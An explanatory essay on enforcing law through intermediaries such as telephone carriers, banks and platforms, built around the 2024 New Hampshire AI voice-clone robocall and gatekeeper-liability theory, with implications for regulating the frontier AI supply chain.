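# Chokepoints and responsible actors: why enforcement targets whoever is easiest to reach, and what follows for frontier AI

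## Who causes a harm, who can prevent it, and who can be reached

Governments often enforce the law through intermediaries, parties whose services a wrongdoer uses but who did not choose the harm. Banks, telephone carriers, online platforms and cloud providers have all served as intermediaries, usually because the person behind the harm was anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Lawmakers and researchers now propose similar enforcement for artificial intelligence (AI), through intermediaries ranging from chipmakers to the websites that distribute finished models. Judging any such proposal requires separate answers to four questions: who caused the harm, who is at fault for it, who could have prevented it most easily, and whom the law can reach. A telephone hoax in New Hampshire in January 2024 shows how much the answers can differ.

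### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that played a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the scheme from subpoenaed emails and an interview with its organiser. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) sets out who did what.

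Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls and wrote the script, including the word "malarkey" because Biden was known for it. On the Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician sent back two versions of the audio in a little over an hour, for $150. The cloned voice came from software on the website of Eleven Labs, a speech-synthesis company. Kramer then sent the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a caller ID number to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that sells automated calling. The number led to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the plan. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line telling people to call the same number to opt out of further calls.

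By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday the firm had placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a sister company, Life Corp. Life passed the calls to telephone carriers, and Lingo Telecom was the first carrier for some of them. Lingo counted 3,978 in its response to an FCC subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

Lingo was the first to face consequences. On February 6, sixteen days after the calls, the FCC ordered it to stop originating illegal robocalls. The same day, the agency told every other American carrier that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic without legal risk if Lingo had not dealt with the problem within 48 hours. In May the FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and stricter checks on its customers. The fine was for a breach of Lingo's own duties. According to In Compliance Magazine, the company had given the calls the highest grade of attestation, the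 label a carrier uses to vouch for a number to the carriers further along, without verifying the caller ID.

Kramer's penalties were larger on paper. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had individually checked and doubling the total because the conduct was deliberate and egregious. He was still refusing to pay in December 2025, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He is not yet legally required to pay, because the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that an FCC fine isn't binding until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The department has five years from the date of the order to sue Kramer, until September 2029, and the fine accrues no interest in the meantime. No such suit against him has come to light.

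Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, eleven of voter suppression and eleven of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the defence relied on the exact wording of the statutes. The national party had not sanctioned the primary, so the defence argued that it was a straw poll not covered by the voter-suppression law. The defence also pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

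That left a civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three individual voters. All three companies (Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting) settled, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. Kramer never answered the complaint, so in November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment ordering him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and barring him from similar schemes nationwide. He told reporters he would not pay that money either. The FCC's order records no penalty against the magician or Eleven Labs.

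### Four questions, and why the answers differ

In the loosest sense, everyone in the chain caused the calls, because Kramer would have had to replace the magician, the cloning software, the calling firm or the carriers if any of them had been missing. In a narrower and more useful sense, Kramer caused them, because his own choice produced the harm. A person or organisation in that position is called the primary wrongdoer, or the responsible actor.

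Fault is harder to settle. Kramer said that neither the magician nor Voice Broadcasting, the company that placed the calls, knew what he was doing. That is plausible for the magician but harder to believe of Voice Broadcasting, which had the recording and added a sentence to it. Lingo told reporters in a statement printed by Fortune (2024) that it was "not involved whatsoever in the production of these calls" and had followed every federal rule. Nobody disputes the first claim, but the FCC's proposed fine rested on rejecting the second. The FCC and the jury reached opposite conclusions even about Kramer, though they were applying different laws. The FCC's case concerned a falsified caller ID, while the jury's concerned voter suppression and impersonation.

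Who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost is a separate question. Tort lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, and a long tradition in law and economics would hold it liable. On the facts in the FCC's order, the best candidate is Voice Broadcasting, because it alone had the recording, the list of voters and the instruction to display a particular number. If it had asked whose number that was, it might have ended the scheme. Lingo saw call traffic and had to either rely on what its customer told it or check. Eleven Labs could perhaps have refused to clone a sitting president's voice, but it would then have had to refuse satirists too.

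*Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), uses the example of a chatbot that gives false medical information. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the output and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that reasonable people will rank these options differently. For deliberate misuse, they suggest that the principle may put the burden on the user, who decides whether to do harm. This is true but doesn't help much, because Kramer could have prevented the calls by not making them, but he wanted to make them. A rule that puts the burden on the wrongdoer works only if the law can be enforced against him.

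Reach is therefore a separate question, and it has several parts: identifying the person, getting him before a court, proving the case and collecting the penalty. The calls were traced from Lingo to Life to Voice Broadcasting to Kramer, who had believed that a call with a faked number could not be traced. Life's answer to a subpoena, dated February 7, showed the FCC whose calls they were. Kramer lives in the United States and he stood trial. Enforcement against him failed only at the last two steps, proof and collection. Against an anonymous caller overseas, it would probably have failed at identification. Lingo could be reached at every step, because a carrier depends each day on other carriers accepting its calls, and the FCC could put that at risk with a single public notice.

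The four questions therefore have different answers for that evening's calls. Kramer and his several helpers caused them. Kramer was at fault, and so was Lingo if the FCC was right. Voice Broadcasting could probably have stopped the calls most easily, but Lingo was the party the FCC could get to act within days.

### Intermediaries, chokepoints and the tools of the state

A chokepoint is a service that many wrongdoers need, that few firms supply and that is slow or costly to replace. Not every intermediary meets this test, and Lingo did not. It accounted for well under half of the 9,581 calls, and the rest presumably went out through other carriers, so Kramer's campaign would have gone ahead in some form even if Lingo had refused its calls. American carriers taken together come closer to being a chokepoint, which is why the FCC's notice to all of them mattered more than its letter to one.

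A state can act through an intermediary in four ways.

- It can impose liability. When the penalty is for failing to prevent someone else's wrong, lawyers speak of gatekeeper liability.
- It can impose duties to check and report. The commonest is know-your-customer (KYC), a duty to verify who a customer is and, in some schemes, what the customer is doing. Lingo's settlement included one, along with a duty to know the companies that send it traffic. An executive order of 2021 set out to extend KYC to American cloud providers with foreign clients.
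- It can order the intermediary to block a customer, a transaction or a whole class of sales. American export controls on advanced AI chips, in force in various versions since late 2022, belong here.
- It can apply informal pressure, through a phone call, a warning letter or a public rebuke with no legal order behind it. The intermediary complies because the official has other powers over it, and a court may never see the exchange.

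Agencies combine these four methods. Within seven months, Lingo faced a cease-and-desist letter, a threat that other carriers would block its traffic, a fine and new checking duties. Informal pressure is the least documented of the four methods, so its extent is the hardest to measure.

### The AI supply chain

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and ask at each what the law could usefully demand. Their map includes data suppliers, and also outside platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, which they describe as the last major chokepoint before a harm occurs. It has no separate place for the model host, a site from which others download or run AI models, though hosts matter a good deal once a model is in circulation. Put in order, the main links can see and stop the following:

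- The chip maker knows who buys its processors and how many, but not what they will compute, and can only sell or refuse to sell.
- The compute provider, which rents out chips by the hour, already meters each customer's usage for billing and can cut off access at once, but learns the purpose of a job only by looking more closely than most clients would like.
- The developer, which trains the model, sees its abilities in testing and can build in refusals, delay release or withhold it.
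- The model host sees which files people upload and how often others download them, and can take a file down but cannot recall the copies.
- The company deploying the model in a product sees the setting and usually the requests, and can filter them or close an account.
- The user knows what the output is for, and can decline to do harm with it.

Parties lower on that list know more about what the AI is being used for, but there are more of them to supervise. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that intervention near the top is blunt, because a restriction on chips affects medical research as heavily as weapons work. Intervention near the bottom can be precise, but somebody has to monitor individual uses. The top is attractive because a few companies dominate it. Curl and Rozenshtein report that Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent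 of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that leading factories use. The two argue that such concentrated infrastructure becomes more valuable to a regulator when the people misusing AI are foreign, anonymous or too many to pursue.

The Biden recording involved the same chain of actors. Eleven Labs was both the developer and the deploying company, the magician was the user, and the telephone firms were the outside platforms that turned an audio file into a public harm. Controls on chipmakers would not have been a sensible way to stop a $150 voice clone, but they might work for a months-long training run on thousands of processors. The right actor to target may therefore depend on which of the two a rule is meant to catch.

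### Three views of the practice

On one view, enforcement through intermediaries is efficient. The injunction against Kramer binds Kramer, whereas the checks that Lingo accepted apply to every customer it takes on afterwards. If a carrier can block a call for pennies and the caller will never pay his fine, the same effort improves safety more when directed at the carrier.

A more suspicious view is that regulators' incentives push enforcement toward reachable targets, even where this prevents less harm. Agencies need results to report, and a licensed company that wants to stay in business settles faster than a defiant individual goes to trial. The New Hampshire case supports this view only modestly. The government could count on getting money only from the carrier, Lingo, but the FCC fined Kramer six times what it took from the company, and the state tried him before a jury.

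Others object that targeting intermediaries is unjust, even if the benefits outweigh the costs. They argue that the intermediary did not choose the harm, so making it pay or police others burdens the wrong party. Its lawful customers also suffer if it turns them away to avoid penalties, a response known as over-compliance. The objection is weaker for Lingo, which by the FCC's account broke a rule that applied to it directly, than for a firm that has followed every rule and faces a penalty anyway.

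Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether closing a chokepoint stops the harm or moves it to another route (displacement), and about how many lawful customers lose service for each wrongdoer shut out. They also disagree about whether pressure on an intermediary helps investigators find the culprit, as Life's subpoena response did, or becomes a substitute for looking. Other disagreements are legal and moral, chiefly over what an intermediary must know or intend before it shares the blame. AI adds a difficulty that the telephone network did not. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, resembles a carrier because strangers misuse its service, but it also resembles Kramer because it chose what to make. The three views treat it very differently depending on which resemblance matters more.

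## The case for targeting whoever can block the harm

People who think enforcement through intermediaries is efficient usually begin with deterrence. They conclude that the law often cannot make a wrongdoer stop, so they look for someone else in the chain whose behaviour a penalty would change.

### Why penalties on the wrongdoer can fail

The usual model comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) explains that a rational offender goes ahead if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million deters as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000. Because investigators cost money and fines do not, the cheapest policy in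 Becker's model combines very large fines with few investigators.

That policy fails when the offender cannot pay. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000. He loses everything either way, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful he is.

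Suppose a telephone scammer expects to make $1 million, has a 1 percent chance of getting caught, and hides all but $50,000 of his money where courts can't reach it. His expected penalty is at most 1 percent of $50,000, or $500. Raising the fine above $50,000 would make no difference, because courts couldn't collect the excess. Even if he were certain to be caught, he would lose only $50,000 and keep the rest. To deter him with fines alone at the current detection rate, courts would have to be able to collect more than $100 million from him.

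This scammer is both hard to catch and unable to pay. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, says economists had long treated these two problems as one and proposes separating them. The remedies differ, because extra investigators can help catch a rich fugitive but can't help when a defendant who is already in court has no money.

Shavell discusses several remedies for defendants who cannot pay. Prison can deter people without money, but it is expensive for society and someone still has to catch them. If the scammer had a 1 percent chance of being caught, he would have to dread his sentence as much as losing $100 million. The state can also require insurance or a minimum level of assets before anyone takes up a risky activity. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both requirements can exclude people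 with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part, and that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot observe what they do. These requirements suit motorists and factory owners better than criminals, who are unlikely to buy insurance.

Another remedy on Shavell's list is to extend liability to people who have some relationship with the person causing the harm. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control that person's behavior. The law already does this in ordinary settings. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman 2004) gives the examples of a bar that serves a customer who then drives drunk and a car owner who lends the car to someone who causes an accident.

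### Moving the penalty to the carrier

The scammer's telephone carrier earns $20,000 from his business and faces a 50 percent chance of a $100,000 fine if it carries his calls. Its expected fine is $50,000, so it does better to drop him. At the same odds, any fine above $40,000 would have been enough. The carrier makes the same calculation as the scammer, but it has an address, call records and money in the bank, and it earns much less from the fraud than he does.

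The scammer can respond by offering the carrier more. With $1 million at stake, he could raise his offer from $20,000 to $60,000, and a carrier that cared only about money would accept. The rule would still have raised his costs by $40,000, compared with $500 for the direct penalty. A smaller operator who expected to make only $30,000 could not afford to cover the carrier's risk and would have to give up. To price out the larger one, the expected fine would have to approach his whole gain, which at a 50 percent chance means a fine of about $2 million. The agency could instead threaten the carrier with something worse than a fine, as the FCC did when it told other carriers they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic.

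A carrier can be judgment-proof too. If the firm in the example were a shell company with $10,000, its expected fine would be $5,000 and it would keep the scammer as a customer. In Shavell's model, this problem is partly solved by penalising only harm that follows a failure to take reasonable care (negligence) rather than every harm (strict liability). Suppose a $2,000 check would cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10 percent to 5 percent. The check is worth making because it prevents $5,000 of loss on average. Under strict liability, a firm with only $30,000 would save just $1,500 by checking, so it wouldn't bother. Under negligence, checking would spare the same firm its entire expected liability of $3,000, so it would check. This is an argument for giving thinly funded intermediaries definite steps to take and protecting those that take them, though even this fails with firms that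 have almost nothing to lose.

### The least-cost avoider

The arithmetic shows that a penalty can change the carrier's behaviour, but not that the carrier is the right party to penalise. For that, supporters turn to Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a federal judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. It follows that the burden should usually fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest expense.

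Suppose the scammer plans to call 50,000 people. Each of them could spend $10 on call-screening software, for a total of $500,000. Or the carrier could spend $2,000 finding out who its customer is and whether he has any right to the number he displays. The carrier can prevent the harm more cheaply. It may have done nothing wrong in the ordinary sense, but Calabresi's test does not depend on blame.

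The law has to choose whom to charge because the parties can't always settle the matter by contract. Reinier Kraakman, a Harvard law professor, discusses this in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), which concerns employers who must pay for harm done by their workers. An employer and a worker may be able to divide the bill by contract, but he argues that whom the law charges still matters when the worker could never pay and when there are limits on what the parties can arrange. Both reasons apply to the telephone network. A scammer's promise to repay the carrier's fines would be worthless, and 50,000 strangers who don't yet know that they are targets will not jointly pay a carrier to check, even if it can do so cheaply.

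Calabresi's test is hard to apply in practice because regulators rarely know what prevention would cost each party. It also compares only the parties on a single route to the harm. A carrier might be able to stop this scammer for $2,000 without preventing any harm, if he can sign up with a competitor the same afternoon.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) asks when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it but could prevent it by withholding their cooperation. It describes liability for them as a supplement to direct deterrence. Its cases come mostly from corporate fraud, where lawyers and accountants can refuse to take part. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) quotes the four conditions Kraakman set and applies them to the internet.

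The misconduct must be serious, and the state must be unable to deter it with practicable penalties. The scammer meets this test, but a large hospital or manufacturer generally does not, because a court can find it and make it pay. Kraakman says in his later article that well-funded wrongdoers are better left to bear their own liability. What counts as "practicable" is open to argument, since a government could catch many more scammers if it hired enough investigators. Somebody has to judge how much spending on direct enforcement is reasonable before the state turns to the carrier.

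Private incentives to stop the wrong must be missing or too weak, because otherwise liability adds only expense. An auditor, for example, has a reputation to protect. If it misses a fraud, investors will be warier of its other clients, who may then take their business elsewhere. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers* (2001), doubted that this pressure is often sufficient. He argued that a rational gatekeeper weighs the fee it can earn now against later damage to its reputation, just as the company it vouches for does. Anyone who thinks a company's concern for its reputation won't keep it honest therefore has to explain why an auditor's would. The carrier has even less reason to be careful, because the people the scammer cheats are mostly not its customers.

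The gatekeeper must also be able and willing to prevent the wrong reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. This condition separates a chokepoint from an ordinary intermediary. Kraakman wrote in 1998 that success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers by dealing with someone else, especially when the wrong is intentional. If nineteen out of twenty carriers refuse a scammer and the last can carry all his calls, the public gains almost nothing from the refusals.

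Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the wrong at reasonable cost, which depends on the gatekeeper's role. As Zittrain explains, Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report what they notice, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. A carrier that must refuse customers who cannot prove their identity is a bouncer, which is fairly cheap, but asking an online message board's operator to decide whether one stranger's accusation against another is true makes it a chaperone to people it has never met. Kraakman also counted burdens on innocent third parties as part of the cost, including friction between a firm and its lawful customers.

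### Why payment firms qualify and virus-fighters may not

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning across the internet is Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley's *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability* (2005). They objected that American law gave internet companies broad exemptions on the ground that these companies were passive, and thought liability should depend instead on who the least-cost avoider was. They expected this to be an intermediary more often online than offline, for three reasons: a particular intermediary that handles a large class of transactions is easier to identify, cheaper information makes it less expensive for the intermediary to monitor its users, and users are more often anonymous, which makes remedies against them less effective.

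Payment firms were their strongest case. A few companies dominated the market, so an illegal seller who lost access to them would struggle to find another way to get paid. Mann reports in *Regulating Internet Payment Intermediaries* that shoppers made at least 80 percent of their internet purchases by credit card in 2002. Officials were already acting on the idea. In an email that McCullagh shared with his mailing list in *How to regulate the Net* (2005), Belzley pointed to an agreement between payment firms and Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, to end online cigarette sales. Researchers later studied goods advertised by spam to test whether sellers could easily find another way to collect money.

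Mann and Belzley set out three ways to use an intermediary. A court can make it pay damages, the law can require it to remove material after proper notice, or the government can give it a "hot list" of parties it must not serve. A hot list suits payment firms because the government identifies the parties and the firm only has to refuse them. That makes Kraakman's condition about the cost of detection much easier to meet, provided the list is accurate.

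They were more doubtful about viruses, spam, phishing and hacking, citing a lack of strong intermediaries and the market incentives that already exist. A virus that sells nothing, for example, creates no payment for a card company to refuse. They also thought private incentives were, in Kraakman's terms, strong enough, because intermediaries were already making substantial efforts against these harms without any threat of liability. In their view, that made a new penalty less likely to be justified.

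That judgement was about the market of 2005, and other scholars contest the wider assumption behind it. Spier and Van Loo (2024), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that courts and legislators gave platforms immunity partly because they speculated that the market would make platforms police bad actors, and that decades of legal and economic research do not support that confidence. They also deny that liability inevitably has a harmful chilling effect on useful services. Mann and Belzley did not endorse any particular scheme, even for payment firms. They thought the choice should depend on the benefit of suppressing the misconduct, after subtracting the burden on intermediaries and innocent users.

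### When the theory favours leaving intermediaries alone

The same reasoning gives several grounds for not using a gatekeeper, the plainest being that there may not be one. In a peer-to-peer network, people's computers exchange files directly, without a central service that an official could order to stop. Mann and Belzley thought that regulating intermediaries was less useful wherever wrongdoers could adopt such networks. Zittrain observed that the Supreme Court's 2005 decision against the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical effect on the distribution and use of peer-to-peer software. He expected frustrated regulators to turn to software developers, and perhaps to ask them to build programs that they could recall or alter after installation.

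Competition between gatekeepers can also waste effort. Huang describes two banks that both screen customers at the level best for society. Either bank can gain by screening a little harder, because money launderers will then prefer its rival. The rival responds by screening harder too, and both end up screening too much. This pushes launderers from one bank to the other without deterring them, and some lawful customers lose their accounts.

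Liability does little good if the intermediary cannot monitor the conduct that causes the harm. Kraakman notes that holding an employer liable for accidents it cannot monitor is unlikely to reduce them and may make people less safe, because the employer's payment lowers the liability that the careless worker expects to face. Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for misconduct. Kraakman credits the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen with showing in 1994 that a firm liable for all its employees' crimes may choose not to investigate them. Investigation deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to discover the rest and charge the firm. Possible solutions include penalising only firms that fail to monitor, or keeping the results of an internal investigation out of the case against the firm.

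However, rules that excuse careful firms lead firms to spend heavily on looking careful. Partnoy complained that investment banks, accountants and law firms put great effort into building legal defences while missing more and more frauds. He proposed making them liable for a fixed share, perhaps 10 percent, of whatever the fraudulent company had to pay, whether or not they had been careful. Other scholars had used Kraakman's framework to argue against the existing liability of gatekeepers altogether. According to Partnoy, Howell Jackson did so for lawyers and Stephen Choi for the banks that underwrite share sales.

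Requiring firms to police others also raises the question of who supervises those firms. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) examines rules that make large firms inspect their business partners and punish violations. He thinks such rules are a promising tool for regulators who are short of resources, but warns that badly designed ones would give private companies wide and unaccountable authority over others. Calabresi's comparison of prevention costs can easily leave out this danger, since a firm's power over its customers is not a compliance expense.

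The efficiency argument doesn't justify giving up on the wrongdoer either. Huang points out that a gatekeeper's risk of liability depends partly on how many of the wrongdoers it serves the authorities identify. If a government raises the penalties for fraud and saves money by detecting less of it, as Becker's model would recommend, gatekeepers have less to fear from letting fraudsters in. The carrier in the example dropped its customer because it faced a 50 percent chance of a fine. If the authorities stopped tracing the scammer's calls and that chance fell to 10 percent, the expected fine would be $10,000, less than the $20,000 the carrier stands to gain by keeping him, so it would keep him.

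## The claim that regulators drift toward easy targets

The case for penalising intermediaries assumes that regulators compare the possible targets and pick the one where enforcement prevents the most harm for the money. Sceptics think agencies instead pick whoever is easiest to reach, even when another target would prevent more harm. We can call this tendency drift.

Some wrongdoers are beyond any agency's reach, so part of the claim is hard to dispute. The contested part is that agencies have their own reasons to prefer a target that is easier to reach, even when they could pursue the wrongdoer.

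### Elephants and mice

In *Of Elephants, Mice, and Privacy* (1998), the law professor Peter Swire used elephants and mice as a metaphor for how easily the law can reach someone. Elephants are large organisations with major operations in a country. They are powerful and thick-skinned but cannot hide, so they will probably have to obey whatever law the country passes. Mice are small, mobile operators, such as a pirate site that reopens as soon as its host removes it. Swire noted in *Elephants and mice revisited* (2005) that mice disguise their identity, dispute jurisdiction and hide their assets, and that catching one does little good because there are usually others.

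Swire was mainly interested in which country's law governs an internet dispute. Small actors, his "mice", rarely litigate this question, so most of the cases involve large firms, his "elephants". A long list of judgments against large firms may therefore reflect who appears in court as well as whom officials prefer to pursue.

Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, explained in *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty* (1998) why jurisdiction favours the same targets. A country may claim authority over any act abroad that does harm at home, but it can usually punish only people or property within its borders. American antitrust law could change the behaviour of reinsurers in London because they wanted to keep their contracts with American firms. Someone abroad who sends illegal material over the internet often has nothing comparable to lose.

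Governments regulate what is within their borders, including users, internet providers, hardware and software. Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy* gives an example from December 1995, when Bavaria's justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service with offices and staff in Germany, for carrying discussion groups with material that broke German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups, but with the technology of the time it could not block them in Germany alone, so its customers everywhere lost access.

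Goldsmith and Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, developed the argument in their book *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). One of their examples, which Gannon recounts in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, is SeaLand, a former offshore platform whose operators sold web hosting outside any country's jurisdiction. The operators still needed card companies to process payments, telephone and satellite companies to carry data, and internet providers to deliver it. Governments could reach all of those firms without going to the platform.

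Goldsmith and Wu argue that such controls can work without being perfect, because making an activity harder or more expensive reduces it. Movius (2007), reviewing their book, objects that they give too little weight to users who get around controls. Either way, Goldsmith and Wu's argument shows that a government can start with intermediaries because it has no alternative. It doesn't establish that a particular intermediary was the best target, and Goldsmith said in 1998 that he was not defending any regulation as a good idea.

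Ability to pay can matter even when an agency can identify everyone involved. Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* compares American agencies that found lawbreaking by a large company's contractors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could have acted directly against the call centres that banks hired, but it made the banks police them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, by contrast, the government sued both the oil company BP and its contractor Transocean, which owned the drilling platform. BP paid close to $20 billion and Transocean $1.4 billion. Van Loo points out that Transocean, unlike a call centre, was one of the largest companies in its business. This fits the idea that agencies sue the direct wrongdoer when it is big enough to be worth suing. But it is weak evidence, because the two agencies worked under different laws and BP was itself involved, as part-owner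 of the rights to the oil.

### Familiar powers and countable wins

Agencies also tend to use the legal powers they already have. A bank or a telephone carrier has a regulator that knows its managers, holds its records and can threaten its business. Pursuing the stranger behind a fraud means starting a new investigation, perhaps under a law that fits badly. *The New Gatekeepers* describes the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) response to games in Amazon's app store that let children run up large bills. Independent developers made the games, set the prices and kept 70 percent of the money. The FTC sued Amazon over the parts of the sale that Amazon controlled, because it had described the charges inconspicuously and allowed purchases without a password. A federal court agreed that the notice was inadequate. Amazon was at fault for its own conduct, but the judgment also gave it a reason to police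 every developer in the store.

The way agencies measure success may also draw them toward easy targets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, reported a record 755 enforcement actions for the 2014 fiscal year and cited its totals when asking Congress for money. Velikonja's *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016) re-examined fifteen years of these figures. Many of the actions were second or third proceedings against the same defendant for the same misconduct, and their share of the total rose from 23 to 34 percent. After correcting for this and other problems, Velikonja found that enforcement had been roughly steady between 2002 and 2014 but had shifted toward violations that were easier to prosecute. Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) gives the example of companies that file their financial reports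 late, which the SEC can prosecute without proving intent. The SEC replied that it was open about how it counted.

Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less* describes a later study by Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Dain Donelson of the timing of 13,547 SEC cases from 2000 to 2020. The agency filed 115 percent more cases in September, the last month of its reporting year, than in an average month. The September cases were less often complex, and fines averaged $138,000, compared with $270,000 in other months. The surge was larger when the party opposing the president led congressional oversight and when the year's count was lagging behind the previous year's, as one would expect if officials were managing the annual total. Any office with a deadline will finish some work just before it, though, and simpler cases might bring lower fines anyway.

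The SEC research supports only the claim that counting cases draws an agency toward easy ones. None of this evidence shows a move from wrongdoers to intermediaries, since a company that files late has broken the rule itself. But cases against intermediaries are often easy too, as Lingo's settlement suggests.

The SEC has since rejected the emphasis on numbers. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in April 2026 that it had turned away from approaches that "prioritized volume and record-setting penalties" and toward holding individual wrongdoers to account (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The agency also complained that some earlier cases showed "a bias for volume of cases brought" (Patterson Belknap, *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*). It filed 456 actions in fiscal year 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before. Better Markets (2026), a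 group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, responded that the agency was trying to explain away a steep decline in enforcement.

The number of cases filed can't by itself settle that argument, because an agency will file fewer whether it is choosing better cases or has stopped trying. The total money ordered can't settle it either, because a single case can account for most of it. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that the SEC obtained a record $17.9 billion in orders that year, of which $14.9 billion came from one judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

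### How the count can mislead

A hypothetical example shows how much an agency's record of wins can differ from the harm it prevents. Suppose the agency can investigate either the person who runs a fraud (the originator) or an intermediary whose service he uses. Closing the intermediary's service prevents some harm, but most of the fraud moves to a competitor.

| | Case against the originator | Case against the intermediary |
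|---|---|---|
| Staff-years needed | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 90% |
| Harm prevented by a win, after displacement | 60 units | 1 unit |
| Wins per staff-year | 0.067 | 1.8 |
| Expected harm prevented per staff-year | 4 units | 1.8 units |

With 30 staff-years, the agency could bring ten cases against originators and expect to win two, preventing 120 units of harm. Or it could bring 60 cases against intermediaries and expect to win 54, preventing 54 units. Under the second plan, it would win 27 times as many cases but prevent less than half as much harm.

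An official who reports 54 wins and a 90 percent success rate will have an easier budget hearing than one who reports two wins and eight defeats. This can happen without anyone being corrupt or lazy, because wins are easy to count and the 66 units of harm that the other plan would have prevented never appear in any report.

### Enforcement on private budgets

The table also leaves out the intermediaries' staff time. Suppose each win obliges a firm to employ two people for a year to check its customers. The 54 wins would then require 108 staff-years of private labour, more than three times the agency's own budget. Counting everyone's time, the plan prevents about 0.4 units per staff-year, not 1.8. The agency has little reason to notice the extra labour, because the firms, and eventually their customers, pay for it.

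The rules Van Loo studied make large companies police their business partners without compensation. They appeal to agencies partly because, as his figures show, a large company can have more compliance staff than its regulator. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance employees in 2016, whereas the CFPB had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. Facebook had recently hired thousands of compliance reviewers, and the FTC, its main regulator, had 1,100 employees in total. Large firms also know more about their partners than an outside inspector would, and can threaten to stop doing business with them.

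The CFPB used this method in its first enforcement action, against Capital One, a credit card company that had hired a call centre to sell extra products to customers with low credit scores. Some of the centre's staff departed from the bank's script and described the products as free, although cardholders paid about $140 million for them over two years. The CFPB found nothing wrong with the script but faulted the bank for poor supervision, imposed $25 million in penalties and required it to audit such contractors on site. The settlement also barred Capital One from recovering the penalty from anyone else, even the call centre, which gave the bank a strong reason to supervise properly.

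Citibank later went further and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. The telemarketing firm knew which calls the bank would review and used a misleading script only on the others. The CFPB fined Citibank $35 million. Van Loo concludes that a monitoring system has to produce results to satisfy the regulator. The case also shows that people can evade a private monitor when they know what it will check.

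Other firms may only pretend to monitor. In an FTC lawsuit, emails showed a health-care company's representative reassuring a telemarketer that the company's written reprimands were meant to cover "all bases". Even a sincere firm can usually do no more than end the contract, and a contractor with many clients may survive losing one. Van Loo cited research finding that more frequent government inspections cut factory pollution by about 3 percent, but knew of no comparable test of enforcement by large firms.

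Van Loo worries about unaccountable power because a firm doing a regulator's work escapes the rules that bind a regulator. It can write its monitoring contracts and decide whom to drop without following the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, or answering requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Courts have seldom treated private companies as arms of the state, even when they perform public functions. A large firm could use the role to put pressure on smaller competitors, or to study a supplier's confidential business information before acquiring that supplier. Customers are unlikely to punish abuses by leaving, because few people switch banks or social networks, and fewer still can judge how well a company polices its contractors.

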